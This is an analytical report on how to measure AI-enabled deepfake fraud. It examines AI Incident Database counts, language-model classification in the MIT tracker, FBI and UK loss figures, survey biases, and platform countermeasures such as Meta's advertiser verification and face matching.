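A fraud can go uncounted if the victim tells nobody, the police publish nothing, no newspaper covers it, or the database's editors don't find the coverage. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the reports in the database by 2024 came from about 1,200 websites and had been submitted by 96 named people.

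Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count of incidents combines: how many people a technology reaches, how often it harms them, and how likely anyone is to record the harm. If the number of people who see deepfake advertisements rises by half, and the share of cases that journalists and editors catch rises by a third, the count doubles even if each viewer is no more likely to lose money.

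Shares have the same weakness. If 10% of all AI incidents were deepfake frauds, but a fraud was three times as likely as any other incident to reach the database, frauds would make up 25% of the entries. If a fraud was only a third as likely to reach it, a recorded share of 25% would mean a true share of 50%. Frauds could be overrepresented because a faked Elon Musk attracts press coverage, or underrepresented because many victims are too ashamed to talk to a reporter.

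### Counting the February batch

The fraud passage in Atherton's February roundup cites 18 impersonation cases, or 17% of the 108 IDs, but omits several frauds that appear only in the full list at the end. The recount below adds any ID whose title describes someone using a faked face, voice or identity to deceive people for profit. The recount excludes incident 1268, the entry on Meta's advertising system.

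This adds eight IDs, which cover the "Phantom Hacker" calls, the Jason Momoa romance scam, the South Korean ring that trafficked people to Cambodia, the Turkish couple, a recently divorced investor who lost one bitcoin, the fake endorsements in Montenegro and Bosnia, the play school owner in Indore, and fake pastors who asked for donations. Two more are unclear. One is a phishing campaign that impersonated Australian government services, but the title mentions no faked person. The other is a deepfake used on Facebook to target the daughter of a Scottish man in a coma, but the title doesn't mention money.

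| Rule | Fraud IDs | Share of all 108 | Dated November to January | Share of the 62 IDs dated in those months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation cases Atherton cited | 18 | 17% | 9 | 15% |
| Plus the eight other frauds | 26 | 24% | 15 | 24% |
| Plus the two unclear cases | 28 | 26% | 17 | 27% |

Half of the 18 cited cases are dated before November 2025, so the passage is a poor guide to what happened from November to January. But many of the other incidents in the batch are old too, and the frauds' share of the total hardly changes when only incidents dated within those three months are counted.

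The rule is debatable, and two of the cases it counts could arguably be excluded. There is little evidence that the "Phantom Hacker" callers used AI, and the Korean ring used its fake identities to recruit victims, not to take their savings. Without those two cases, the count is 24, or 22%.

Atherton's claim that fraud was the "largest" thread holds under any of these rules. The next largest group was sexual imagery, for which he cited ten incident IDs, and the list contains about five more. Still, roughly three-quarters of the batch did not involve deepfake fraud.

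### Mylius's 11 months

Simon Mylius found that fraud and scams led in 11 of 12 months. He used the same archive as Atherton but a different method, which he had described on the AI Incident Database's blog in April 2025. The language model behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker reads the reports attached to each incident and assigns the incident to one of 24 subdomains within seven broad domains of risk.

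The relevant subdomain, "4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", covers more than deepfake fraud. It would include a phishing email written by a chatbot, with no fake face or voice, and targeted manipulation that has nothing to do with money.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* reports that the tracker had assigned 426 incidents, 35% of the archive at the time, to malicious actors. Of these, 329 were in subdomain 4.3 (fraud, scams and manipulation), or about 27% of the archive. In 2025, malicious actors accounted for 57% of incidents. If subdomain 4.3 made up the same share of that group as in the earlier count, it was about 44% of the year's total, compared with 24% in the recount of Atherton's batch. The periods differ, but the breadth of the category probably explains much of the gap.

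With 24 subdomains, a group can also come first without being close to a majority. The February batch averages 36 incidents a month. If nine of those were frauds, another subdomain would need at least ten of the other 27 to overtake fraud. Leading in 11 months out of 12 is good evidence that fraud appeared steadily in the archive rather than in one busy month, but it doesn't show how large the lead was.

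The monthly counts also depend on how Mylius dated the incidents. If he used the dates of the events, the most recent months were still incomplete when he counted them. If he used the dates on which editors added the incidents, the monthly counts partly reflect what Atherton was working on at the time.

The tracker's yearly figures show the same trend as the monthly ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents in subdomain 4.3 rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. It warns that the sample is biased because reporting is voluntary, and asks readers to treat such patterns as "indicative".

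### Testing the language model

A language model can misread a report or invent a detail, so the tracker's categories need checking. When Mylius gave his figure in February, nobody had published a systematic test of them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot with ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports separately, classified each incident by domain, subdomain, cause, severity of harm, and level of risk under the EU's AI Act, and then settled their differences. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those the reviewers had agreed on.

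The two reviewers often disagreed. For severity and EU risk level, whose categories run from low to high, the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The measure weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on EU risk level, which count as "fair" and "moderate" on the usual scale.

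On severity, domain and cause, several models agreed with the settled answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On EU risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero. The researchers then rewrote the instructions for classifying EU risk level, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five classifications. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model.

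Mylius's figure depends on the subdomain. There, the models that scored below the reviewers trailed them by about ten percentage points, or one incident in a sample of ten. The researchers rightly drew no conclusion from this difference, because a model that gets eight out of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

The sample also contained very little fraud. The researchers picked one incident from each of the seven domains and an extra one from each of the three most common, so only two of the ten involved malicious actors. At most two could therefore have been frauds, too few to test whether a model confuses fraud with similar kinds of incident. The final scores are also probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to measure the improvement. They plan a larger study with some incidents held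 back for testing.

These errors probably affect the fraud labels less than the severity ratings. Two careful people can disagree about how badly a false news report harms a society, but a video of a fake Musk selling cryptocurrency is hard to mistake for anything but fraud. Any error in Mylius's figure is more likely to come from which incidents reached the model than from how the model labeled them.

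### What one incident ID stands for

An editor who receives a new story has to decide whether it describes a new incident or another instance of an old one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* illustrates the problem with a Dutch scandal in which the authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused families of benefit fraud. Editors could count the whole affair as one incident or count the harm to each family separately. The paper notes that long-running disinformation campaigns are especially hard to divide into incidents, because the individual fakes keep changing while journalists describe them all as one operation.

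Investment fraud is counted the same way. The whole Quantum AI campaign has one ID, which Atherton had added in the batch before February's (IDs 1153 to 1253), so it isn't part of February's total. The fake Andrew Forrest who promoted Quantum AI has a separate ID that does count towards that total, as does the case of a couple in Florida who lost $45,000.

In 2022 the editors proposed the term "variant" for an incident that has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. Five IDs in the February batch involve a faked Musk. If the editors treated these as variants and kept a single ID, the recount would fall from 26 of 108 to 22 of 104, or 21%. If they gave each of the 5,000 Swedish investors an ID, it would rise to 5,025 of 5,107, or 98%. Nobody would propose counting that way, but the share depends on how the editors divide the same events into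 IDs.

Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a language model to count how often AI systems had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful events rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that summarised large-scale harm, including one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

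Automated collection makes the totals larger still. The OECD's monitor uses software to gather AI incidents from the news, along with "hazards", which are dangers that have not yet caused harm. In September 2026 it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. At about the same time, the numbering in the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* had reached 1,697. Much of the tenfold difference comes from method. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's data for American self-harm cases from 2025, they got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

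### Where the editors looked

Atherton has been open about how his choices shape each batch. For the May 2026 roundup, he searched the Balkan press, and many of the cases he found there dated from 2023 and 2024. Fraud was the largest group in that batch, with 22 IDs, nine of them from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without those nine, fraud would have had 13, fewer than the 16 under political misinformation, although at least one of the 16 was also Bulgarian.

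A search can also lower the share of fraud. In the following quarter, reports of faked election videos in Kosovo led Atherton to search back through the local press. The batch for that quarter contains 15 incidents from Kosovo. Fourteen are political, which is more than half of all the political incidents in the batch, and one is a fraud. Leaving Kosovo out would raise the share of fraud from 18% to almost 20%.

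In the August roundup, Atherton warned that such clusters "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred". He said they partly reflected what he had researched and processed in those months. In September, two of the five incidents on the database's front page concerned American police officers who had used the same company's licence-plate readers to track women they were involved with. Counting by date of entry would suggest a small rise in such stalking that month, even though one of the two cases had been in the news in 2022.

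News coverage also shapes the mix of frauds. Only two of the 26 titles in the February recount mention a faked voice, and none mentions a fake executive deceiving an employee. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about such frauds, whereas a finance minister who discovers a fake of himself is likely to announce it. Mengesha and colleagues add that databases built from news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and scattered harm. Investment advertisements cause both kinds of harm, and news outlets will report on a widow who loses her savings but usually not on a thousand people who lose $250 each.

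### Why the later shares are not a trend

In his February roundup, Atherton only cited example incidents in the text, but in the two later roundups he assigned each incident ID to one group.

| Months in which editors added the IDs | New IDs | Fraud IDs by Atherton's grouping | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 18 | 17% |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 22 | 20% |
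| May to July 2026 | 148 | 27 | 18% |

The groups don't cover the same things. The one for May to July includes "fraud infrastructure", such as the Keitaro domains and two software platforms that scam networks reportedly used. It also includes two scams in which criminals sent the owners of missing dogs AI-generated pictures of their pets and asked for money for the vet. None of these five titles describes a faked person. Under the rule used for the February recount, at most 22 of the 27 would qualify, or 15% of the batch. So, depending on the definition, deepfake fraud's share either rose from 17% to 18% between the February and August roundups or fell from 24% to at most 15%.

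The raw numbers are no better evidence that fraud is growing. Fraud IDs rose from 22 to 27 between the last two batches, but the editors also added 39 more incidents overall. They have been adding IDs faster for some time. Atherton reported just over 60 new IDs for June and July 2025, about 30 a month. Between the beginning of May and mid-September 2026, the numbering advanced by about 50 a month. If fraud stayed at 18% of incidents throughout, the number of new fraud IDs would still rise from about five a month to nine. Some of the faster pace may reflect a real increase in incidents, but the numbering doesn't show how much is due to extra hours of editing.

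Sorting by the date of the event doesn't solve the problem, because cases arrive late. At least 15 of the 27 frauds in the August roundup are dated before May 2026, and one has a placeholder date from 2020. In the February recount, 15 frauds dated from November to January. The next two roundups added at least five more from those months: a fake of the American consumer adviser Clark Howard, the weight-loss videos involving the London hospital, an Indonesian preacher who seemed to be giving money away, a remedy for joint problems in Kosovo, and the voice-cloning call in incident 1566. The count for those three months had grown by at least a third within half a year, and it may grow again.

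Epidemiologists call this reporting delay, and it makes the latest months seem to have had fewer cases than they did. A fair comparison would allow the same time for reports to arrive for every period, use one definition of fraud throughout, and search the same sources with the same effort each time. The database was not set up to do that. Atherton also has editorial reasons not to, since repeating last quarter's search exactly would miss the same countries again.

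### A floor under the true number

The counts are still useful because they can set a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues write that incident databases supply a "hard lower bound", because the true harm cannot be smaller than what people have already recorded. This holds despite the biases described above. If the editors have found 20 frauds from three months, there were at least 20.

The entries set a firm minimum for the number of reported cases but a less certain one for the number of frauds that involved a deepfake, because the database records allegations, and an allegation that AI was used may be wrong. In incident 1566, someone may have imitated the brother-in-law's voice without software, and nobody knows how many of the 5,000 Swedes saw a deepfake.

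The count is also very low. Fenimore Harper found more than 250 fake Keir Starmer advertisements on Meta's platforms in one month. Advertisements and incidents are different units, but a search of one company's advertising library for one politician evidently found far more material than the archive could capture.

Mengesha and colleagues use the bound to narrow a separate estimate. Suppose an analyst estimates from surveys that deepfakes defrauded 10,000 people in some country last year, and is 95% sure that the figure is within a factor of three, between about 3,300 and 30,000. In their model, 20 recorded victims would not change the estimate. If the database had 5,000 well-documented victims, the analyst could rule out any total below 5,000, which would remove about the lowest 11% of the estimate's probability distribution. They concede that the effect is usually limited at current levels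 of reporting.

To say whether a danger is growing, they also need to know how many people face it. In their main example, they estimate that American users had 2.4 million conversations in 2024 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which people sought help with thoughts of self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the risk per conversation fell by more than 40% even though the total harm grew.

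When they tried this with deepfake scams, the result was "unclassifiable". Fraudsters don't publish how many people they target, and hardly anyone reports a failed attempt. They could classify fraud with cloned voices only by measuring exposure as everyone at risk instead of the people fraudsters had tried to deceive. They call that a weak denominator, and think even a crude estimate of the number of people targeted would be more useful.

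## What loss figures for 2025 and 2026 show

Police forces and banks can supply a total for all fraud, which the AI Incident Database lacks, but few of them record AI-enabled fraud separately. Those that do rely largely on what victims tell them.

### The FBI's $893 million

The best-known official figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, with losses of $893 million. These complaints accounted for 2.2% of the roughly one million it received and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

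The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when it contains "a reference to artificial intelligence". It says such labels relate to the medium or tool used in a crime, but a complaint can meet this definition even if the victim never saw or heard a deepfake. The label would cover someone who lost money to a platform called Quantum AI after reading a text message, or someone who suspected that a chatbot had written a fraudster's emails.

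Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the type of crime. The AI-related complaints in the breakdown by crime type add up to 13,496, so about 40% of all AI-related complaints, with losses of some $95 million, fall under no listed type, compared with 24% of complaints overall. The table shows the five crime types with the largest AI-related losses, excluding personal data breaches.

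| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

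Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses, which fits Atherton's emphasis on investment advertisements. But the FBI also describes fraudsters using AI to write thousands of slightly different conversations with potential investors, so this figure doesn't measure deepfake losses alone. Calls that imitate a relative in distress, which fall under confidence and romance fraud, cost victims just over $5 million.

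Business email compromise covers frauds that trick a company into sending money, including those that use a fake chief executive on the phone. The table's figure of $30 million for AI-related losses in this category looks too low. Prosecutors in New York say three people used faked voices and video to take about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026, more than four times that amount. The periods differ and some of the victims were foreign, but $129 million is still a large sum for one group.

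The average loss was about $40,000 in AI-related complaints and $20,700 in all complaints. Part of this gap arises because investment frauds, which cause large losses, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of the total, so the figures don't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can take. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was $145,000 for those related to AI and $118,500 overall. Some of the remaining gap may exist because people who have lost more write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

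The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of over $8 billion and concludes that many victims are unaware of how large a part AI may have played. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the gap would be the same if AI had played no part in the rest of the losses.

Nor can the $893 million show growth, because the FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024.

### The £9.4 billion

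The Guardian's figure of £9.4 billion for British consumers covers all scams, not just AI fraud, over 12 months, not nine. It comes from a survey for the non-profit Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the fraud-prevention service Cifas. According to Cifas' *£9.4 billion stolen from UK consumers in a year* (2025), the research firm Opinium questioned 2,000 adults between 26 February and 10 March 2025. One in five said they had lost money to scammers in the past year, with an average loss of £878.60. Multiplying that share by the average loss and by about 53.5 million adults gives £9.4 billion.

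The most common type was the shopping scam, which affected 45% of the victims. People who paid for goods that never arrived need not have seen a deepfake. The Guardian also wrongly placed the losses in the nine months to November 2025. The interviews had ended in March, and November was when Cifas published the results. Most of the money must have been lost in 2024, before nearly all the incidents on Atherton's February list.

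The estimate is also fragile because each respondent represents nearly 27,000 adults. One more person reporting a £10,000 loss would add about £270 million. Cifas says the researchers removed the top 2% to 5% of reported losses to limit this problem. A year earlier, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Scammers Steal £11.4 Billion from Britons in 1 Year* (2024) gave a higher total. The stricter method may explain the fall, but the series provides no evidence of a rise.

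Other surveys suggest a much smaller problem. *The ripples of scams* (Strange, Leader and Niblett) puts a year's losses at £960 million, about a tenth of the Alliance's figure. The UK government's *Fraud strategy 2026 to 2029* cites the official crime survey for England and Wales, in which around one adult in 14 had been a victim of fraud, not one in five. The Office for National Statistics, which runs that survey, estimated that about three million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved a loss. The victim lost under £250 in 70% of them and at least £10,000 in 1%. If every loss were the lowest possible in its band, the total would be about £740 million, and the true total must be well above that. Estimates of what all fraud costs British consumers therefore differ roughly tenfold, and how much of it involved AI is a further uncertainty.

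The £9.4 billion has nevertheless been presented as a loss from deepfake fraud. *What the UK's £9.4 Billion Loss from Deepfake Fraud Signals*, on the website of IDScan.net, attributes the whole sum to "AI-driven scams" and says it shows a "dramatic acceleration". IDScan.net sells identity checks, which such a trend would make more attractive to buyers.

A second British figure has also been mislabelled as AI fraud. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026) reported that payment fraud had reached £1.28 billion in 2025 and that banks were warning about deepfakes. The text was broadly accurate, but the article's web address labels the entire sum AI-driven. The OECD's incident monitor then listed the figure beside the FBI's $893 million in a machine-written entry, *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams*.

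Criminals probably took much of the £1.28 billion without the victim's knowledge. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, says banks repaid £354.3 million, or 61%, of what customers lost in 2025 through payments they had authorised themselves. That implies losses of about £580 million. If the £1.28 billion covers all bank fraud, the other £700 million came from payments customers hadn't authorised, for instance those made with stolen card details. An advertisement with a fake Martin Lewis can't have persuaded customers to make these payments, since criminals made them, but a cloned voice might get past a bank's telephone security.

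### AI in British police reports

The City of London Police, Britain's lead force for fraud, counted only 956 reports in the year to March 2026 in which victims identified AI as a factor, with losses of £9.6 million. Investment fraud was the largest group, and victims commonly described videos of trusted public figures.

Losses from all reported fraud totalled £3.2 billion that year, according to The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases*. The AI-linked share was therefore 0.3%. The £9.4 billion that others have presented as AI losses is nearly a thousand times the AI losses in the police reports.

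Reports rose by 395% and losses eightfold from the year before, when there were 193 such reports and £1.2 million in losses. Report Fraud (2026), the national reporting service, gives total fraud losses of £2.6 billion for that earlier year, so the AI-linked share was about 0.05%. That share then rose sixfold, which growth in fraud overall can't explain.

A change in reporting might explain part of it. During the year, Report Fraud replaced the much-criticised Action Fraud and began collecting more detail from victims. The Record reports that 92% of account hacks with a financial loss appeared in the second half of the year, when the new system was coming in, and that the police warned against simple comparisons. Their warning concerned hacking, but more detailed questions could also prompt more people to mention AI, as could a year of news stories about deepfakes.

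In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, issued a warning that Investment Week reported under the headline *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026). The figure is probably the police's 395%. If so, it covers fraud of every kind, not only investment scams, and measures a rise from a base of 193 reports.

One alleged victim in the New York case is a British technology firm that reportedly lost about $11.5 million (£8.6 million). If the firm had reported that loss in the same year and mentioned AI, the British police total would have nearly doubled.

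The American share of 4.3% is about 14 times the British one. If the American share held in Britain, AI-linked losses there would be about £137 million instead of £9.6 million. The same tools and much the same advertisements are available in both countries, so the true shares are unlikely to differ that much. Much of the difference must come from who reports fraud and how the authorities decide which losses to label as AI-linked.

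The UK and US shares are no closer for investment fraud alone. The City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) gives losses of £879.8 million from 34,673 reports. Even if all £9.6 million of the UK's AI-linked losses came from investment fraud, they would make up about 1% of that total, compared with 7.3% in the United States.

### Official figures without an AI category

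Australians lost nearly A$260 million to scams in the first nine months of 2025, 16% more than a year earlier, while reports to the government's Scamwatch service fell by 20% to 159,319. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *A surge in scams* cites these figures from the competition regulator. The average loss per report therefore rose by about 45%, to A$1,630. More persuasive fakes could produce that pattern, but it could also appear if people stopped reporting small losses or if criminals moved from shopping scams to investment fraud.

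The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a self-governing British dependency, sorts losses by how the fraud worked. Its *Cyber Threat Update* lists £265,875 lost to false invoices, £259,604 to scam phone calls and £213,200 to romance scams in the year to March 2026. Any of these could involve a cloned voice or a faked face, but the categories don't show whether one was used. Most fraud statistics are sorted this way, so a record total is little help in measuring the role of AI. In the first half of 2026, British organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database, the most ever for that half of the year. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, attributes the surge to account takeovers and identity fraud. Criminals can use face swaps to help commit both, but they can also use stolen passwords.

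Intelligence agencies and police analysts can use evidence that doesn't appear in complaints, such as seized computers and criminals' advertisements to each other. Britain's National Assessment Centre (2026), part of the National Crime Agency, judged it almost certain that criminals would increasingly use deepfakes and voice cloning. It also found that they were using generative AI to enhance existing frauds rather than create entirely new ones. It didn't estimate the money involved.

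The Centre thought phishing was probably the most common way for a fraud to begin. That is hard to reconcile with Atherton's "default business model", unless the phrase refers only to investment fraud. The Centre cites Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime on skilled gangs selling their tools to less skilled ones, and Interpol on the spread of scam compounds beyond South-East Asia. Both support the view that fraud is an organised trade.

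The Centre also suggests that criminals probably need to reach more people to keep their profits up, because banks and the public have become more careful. If so, criminals may be placing more fake advertisements partly because they make less from each person they target, and more advertisements need not mean more money lost.

### Surveys and companies that sell protection

Some of the largest figures for AI fraud come from surveys paid for by companies with a commercial interest in the results. Which?'s *The biggest scams of 2025* cites a survey in which a quarter of British scam calls were "powered by AI". Hiya, a company that sells protection against spam calls, commissioned that survey.

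The count presumably depends on people judging whether a voice was AI, and in the test by Barrington and colleagues, listeners mistook about a third of genuine voices for AI. If the people in Hiya's survey had made that mistake equally often, they would have attributed a third of calls to AI even if no fraudster had used it. A result of a quarter is therefore compatible with almost any true share. The calls Which? describes also include some that use AI voices to pose as the police or Amazon. These voices may be synthetic without being deepfakes, since the victim doesn't know the person supposedly speaking.

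In an August 2024 survey for Starling Bank, 28% of British adults thought someone had tried to defraud them with a cloned voice in the past year. That would be around 15 million people, whereas police received 193 reports mentioning AI of any kind in the year to March 2025. Attempts outnumber losses and few people report a call they hung up on, but a gap that large suggests many respondents were guessing. Surrey Police (2025) repeated the survey figure in a leaflet more than a year later, still describing the period as "in the last year".

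A percentage rise can look large when the starting number is small. The 395% rise in the police figure means 763 more reports, in a country where the official survey estimates over four million frauds a year. Growth rates from companies also need their starting numbers, as does UNODC's 600% rise in mentions of deepfake content.

### Missed deepfakes and misplaced blame

Official labels can err in both directions. Victims who don't notice a deepfake, or don't mention it, make the figure too low. In an experiment by Which?, 514 people watched two real videos and two deepfakes, and hundreds could not identify the fakes. But victims have an advantage over people in such a test, because once their money has gone they know that Musk did not recommend the platform, and may work out that the video was false. The City of London Police describe one victim who found warnings about an AI-generated endorsement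 only after investing.

With the same hindsight, someone who learns that an endorsement was fake may wrongly blame AI when the fraudster used a photograph, as may have happened with some of the Swedish share losses. Victims may also find it less embarrassing to have been fooled by advanced technology than by a false caption.

A simple calculation shows how much these errors matter. Let *d* be the share of reported losses that deepfakes really caused. Suppose victims mention AI for a share *s* of that money, and for a share *f* of the money lost to other fraud. The FBI's labelled share is then:

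*d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × *f* = 4.3%

so that *d* = (4.3% − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The table gives the true share of losses under different assumptions.

| | No other victims mention AI | 2% of other losses | 4% of other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims mention AI for 10% of deepfake losses | 43% | 29% | 5% |
| For 25% | 17% | 10% | 1.4% |
| For 50% | 9% | 5% | 0.7% |

Nobody has measured how often victims of deepfake fraud mention AI, or how often other victims mention it by mistake, and estimates of the deepfake share of losses run from under 1% to over 40%. Even a low rate of mistaken mentions changes the estimate greatly, because ordinary fraud losses are so much larger than those labelled as involving AI. If victims mention AI for half of the money lost to deepfakes, the estimated share is 9% with no mistaken mentions, but 0.7% if victims mistakenly mention AI for 4% of other losses.

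The calculation does limit the most dramatic claims. If deepfakes caused half of all the losses reported to the FBI, victims mentioned AI for less than 9% of the money they lost to deepfakes, even if every mention of AI was correct. That is possible, but nearly all victims would have had to miss or omit the deepfake in the year when news coverage of deepfakes was heaviest. With the British share of 0.3%, deepfakes could have caused no more than 3% of losses if victims mentioned AI for a tenth of the money they lost to deepfakes.

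The equation covers only reported losses. If deepfake victims are more or less ashamed than other fraud victims, deepfakes will account for a different share of unreported fraud than of reported fraud. A single unreported transfer by a company's finance department can also exceed the combined losses in hundreds of consumer complaints.

### Sampling the frauds themselves

Researchers could avoid relying on victims by collecting a representative sample of scams and examining each for signs of a deepfake. No one seems to have published such a study that estimates deepfakes' share of losses. The closest finding is that fake advertisements made up 43% of those about Keir Starmer on Meta's platforms in one month. But that figure covers only advertisements about one politician, who attracted fakes because he was prime minister.

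*Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system that keeps up conversations with live scammers and records what they send, including selfies, payment codes, and pictures of steamed fish and a teddy bear holding a rose. One voice message begins "This is Elon Musk" and then warns about scams. Most victims can't provide a recording like this, though an analyst would still have to test whether the voice was cloned.

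Such conversations start with scammers who are willing to chat, so they would work better for studying romance and cryptocurrency fraud than advertisements for creams. A sample of advertisements should reflect how many people saw each one, since one widely shown fake can matter more than a hundred that nobody saw. Even then, the share of advertisements that use deepfakes would not be the share of losses that come from them. Call-centre records of what drew each person in and how much they paid could connect the two.

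## What platforms, police and lawmakers did in 2025 and 2026

Most of the measures introduced since 2025 aim either to block deepfake advertisements on platforms before anyone sees them or to stop victims' money at banks, which it usually passes through before the fraudster can spend it. Police pursue the people behind the fraud, usually much later, and legislators have been deciding how far platforms and banks should be held responsible for the advertisements and payments that get through.

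### Checking who is advertising

Reuters examined internal documents in which Meta's staff weighed up universal advertiser verification, which means checking every advertiser's identity before accepting an advertisement (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). To buy most advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, a fraudster needs only an account. He can open one with an email address and a made-up name, and open another if Meta bans him.

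Meta's staff believed that verifying advertisers would reduce scams and that they could introduce it in any country in under six weeks. They estimated that it would cost about $2 billion and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue because some advertisers would drop out. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss would be up to $7.9 billion a year. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that 70% of revenue already came from verified advertisers and that verification was "not a silver bullet".

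Google's experience supports him on the second point. It began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and had checked more than 90% of them by 2025, yet the fake Roger Cook appeared in an advertisement on YouTube, which Google owns, that November. The buyer may have been unverified or may have used somebody else's account. In September 2026, Singapore's parliament made it a crime to supply online accounts to criminals. Offenders face up to three years in prison, a fine of S$10,000 and 12 strokes of the cane, according to Sun (2026), in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*.

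Taiwan offers the best evidence of what verification achieves. Its Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs applied it to Google, YouTube, Line, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Before the new rules, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's policies on false advertising or banned products. Regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

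In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that, over about a year, investment scam advertisements fell by 96% and those that impersonated someone fell by 94%. Both sets of figures may be right, because the ministry counted two kinds of advertisement that it had made a priority, and by then it had also built software to scan Meta's advertisements and opened a website where the public could report them. Meta's figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of identity checks alone.

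Many fraudsters could still submit advertisements in Taiwan after the identity checks began. Meta removed over 3.1 million scam advertisements there from January to mid-July 2026, or about 16,000 a day, according to SETN's *Meta公布上半年打詐成果 移除台灣逾310萬則詐騙廣告*. This doesn't contradict the ministry, because removals can also rise when a platform gets better at finding scams.

Many of the blocked advertisements also went elsewhere. If a fraudster spends $300 on an advertisement aimed at Taiwan, Britain and Brazil, and Meta blocks it in Taiwan, Meta's software can spend the whole $300 in the other two countries. In March 2025 Meta's staff wrote that revenue from such advertisements was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move too. Jeff Horwitz tested Meta's system with his own fake investment offer and wrote in the Taipei Times (2025) that he could not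 target Taiwan or Singapore, but could choose the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil. A 29% fall in one country therefore means a smaller fall worldwide, and perhaps a rise in neighbouring countries.

### Matching faces

Unlike advertiser verification, face matching checks the person shown in an advertisement. Meta began testing it in October 2024. As Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) explains, software first reviews every advertisement for signs of a scam. If it flags an advertisement that shows a public figure at risk of impersonation, a second program compares the face with that person's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. The second program converts each face into an embedding, a numerical description of its features, according to Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*. If the faces match and Meta concludes that the advertisement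 is a scam, Meta blocks it. Meta deletes the facial data generated from the advertisement whether or not the faces match.

Meta's face comparison can establish only who is shown, because a good deepfake of Martin Lewis and a genuine photograph of him both match his profile picture. Meta still has to recognise the scam from something else, such as the text or the link. If the first review finds nothing suspicious, Meta doesn't compare the faces.

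Meta says that expanding the system more than doubled the number of fake celebrity advertisements it caught in testing, and that user reports of them per advertisement shown fell by 22% worldwide in the first half of 2025. The company introduced other measures over the same period and did not publish the underlying counts. By September 2025 the system covered nearly 500,000 public figures. Public figures in Britain and the EU had to opt in, although Meta had originally planned to enrol people and let them opt out.

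The half a million may not include specialists such as David Amron. The system also has no profile picture to compare when the doctor is invented, and no face to match when a scam plays a cloned voice over stock footage. Some scams don't need a familiar face. In October 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and online manipulation, reported in *Grandma got her gun* that advertisements for fake gun permits were reaching millions of people on Meta's platforms, often with AI-generated material aimed at older people and veterans.

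Singapore police had disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts that impersonated senior officials in roughly a year. On 24 September 2025 they ordered Meta to use enhanced face matching for key government office holders and to prioritise reports from users in Singapore, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). Fakes of the officials covered by the order became less common, but fraudsters switched to impersonating people it didn't cover.

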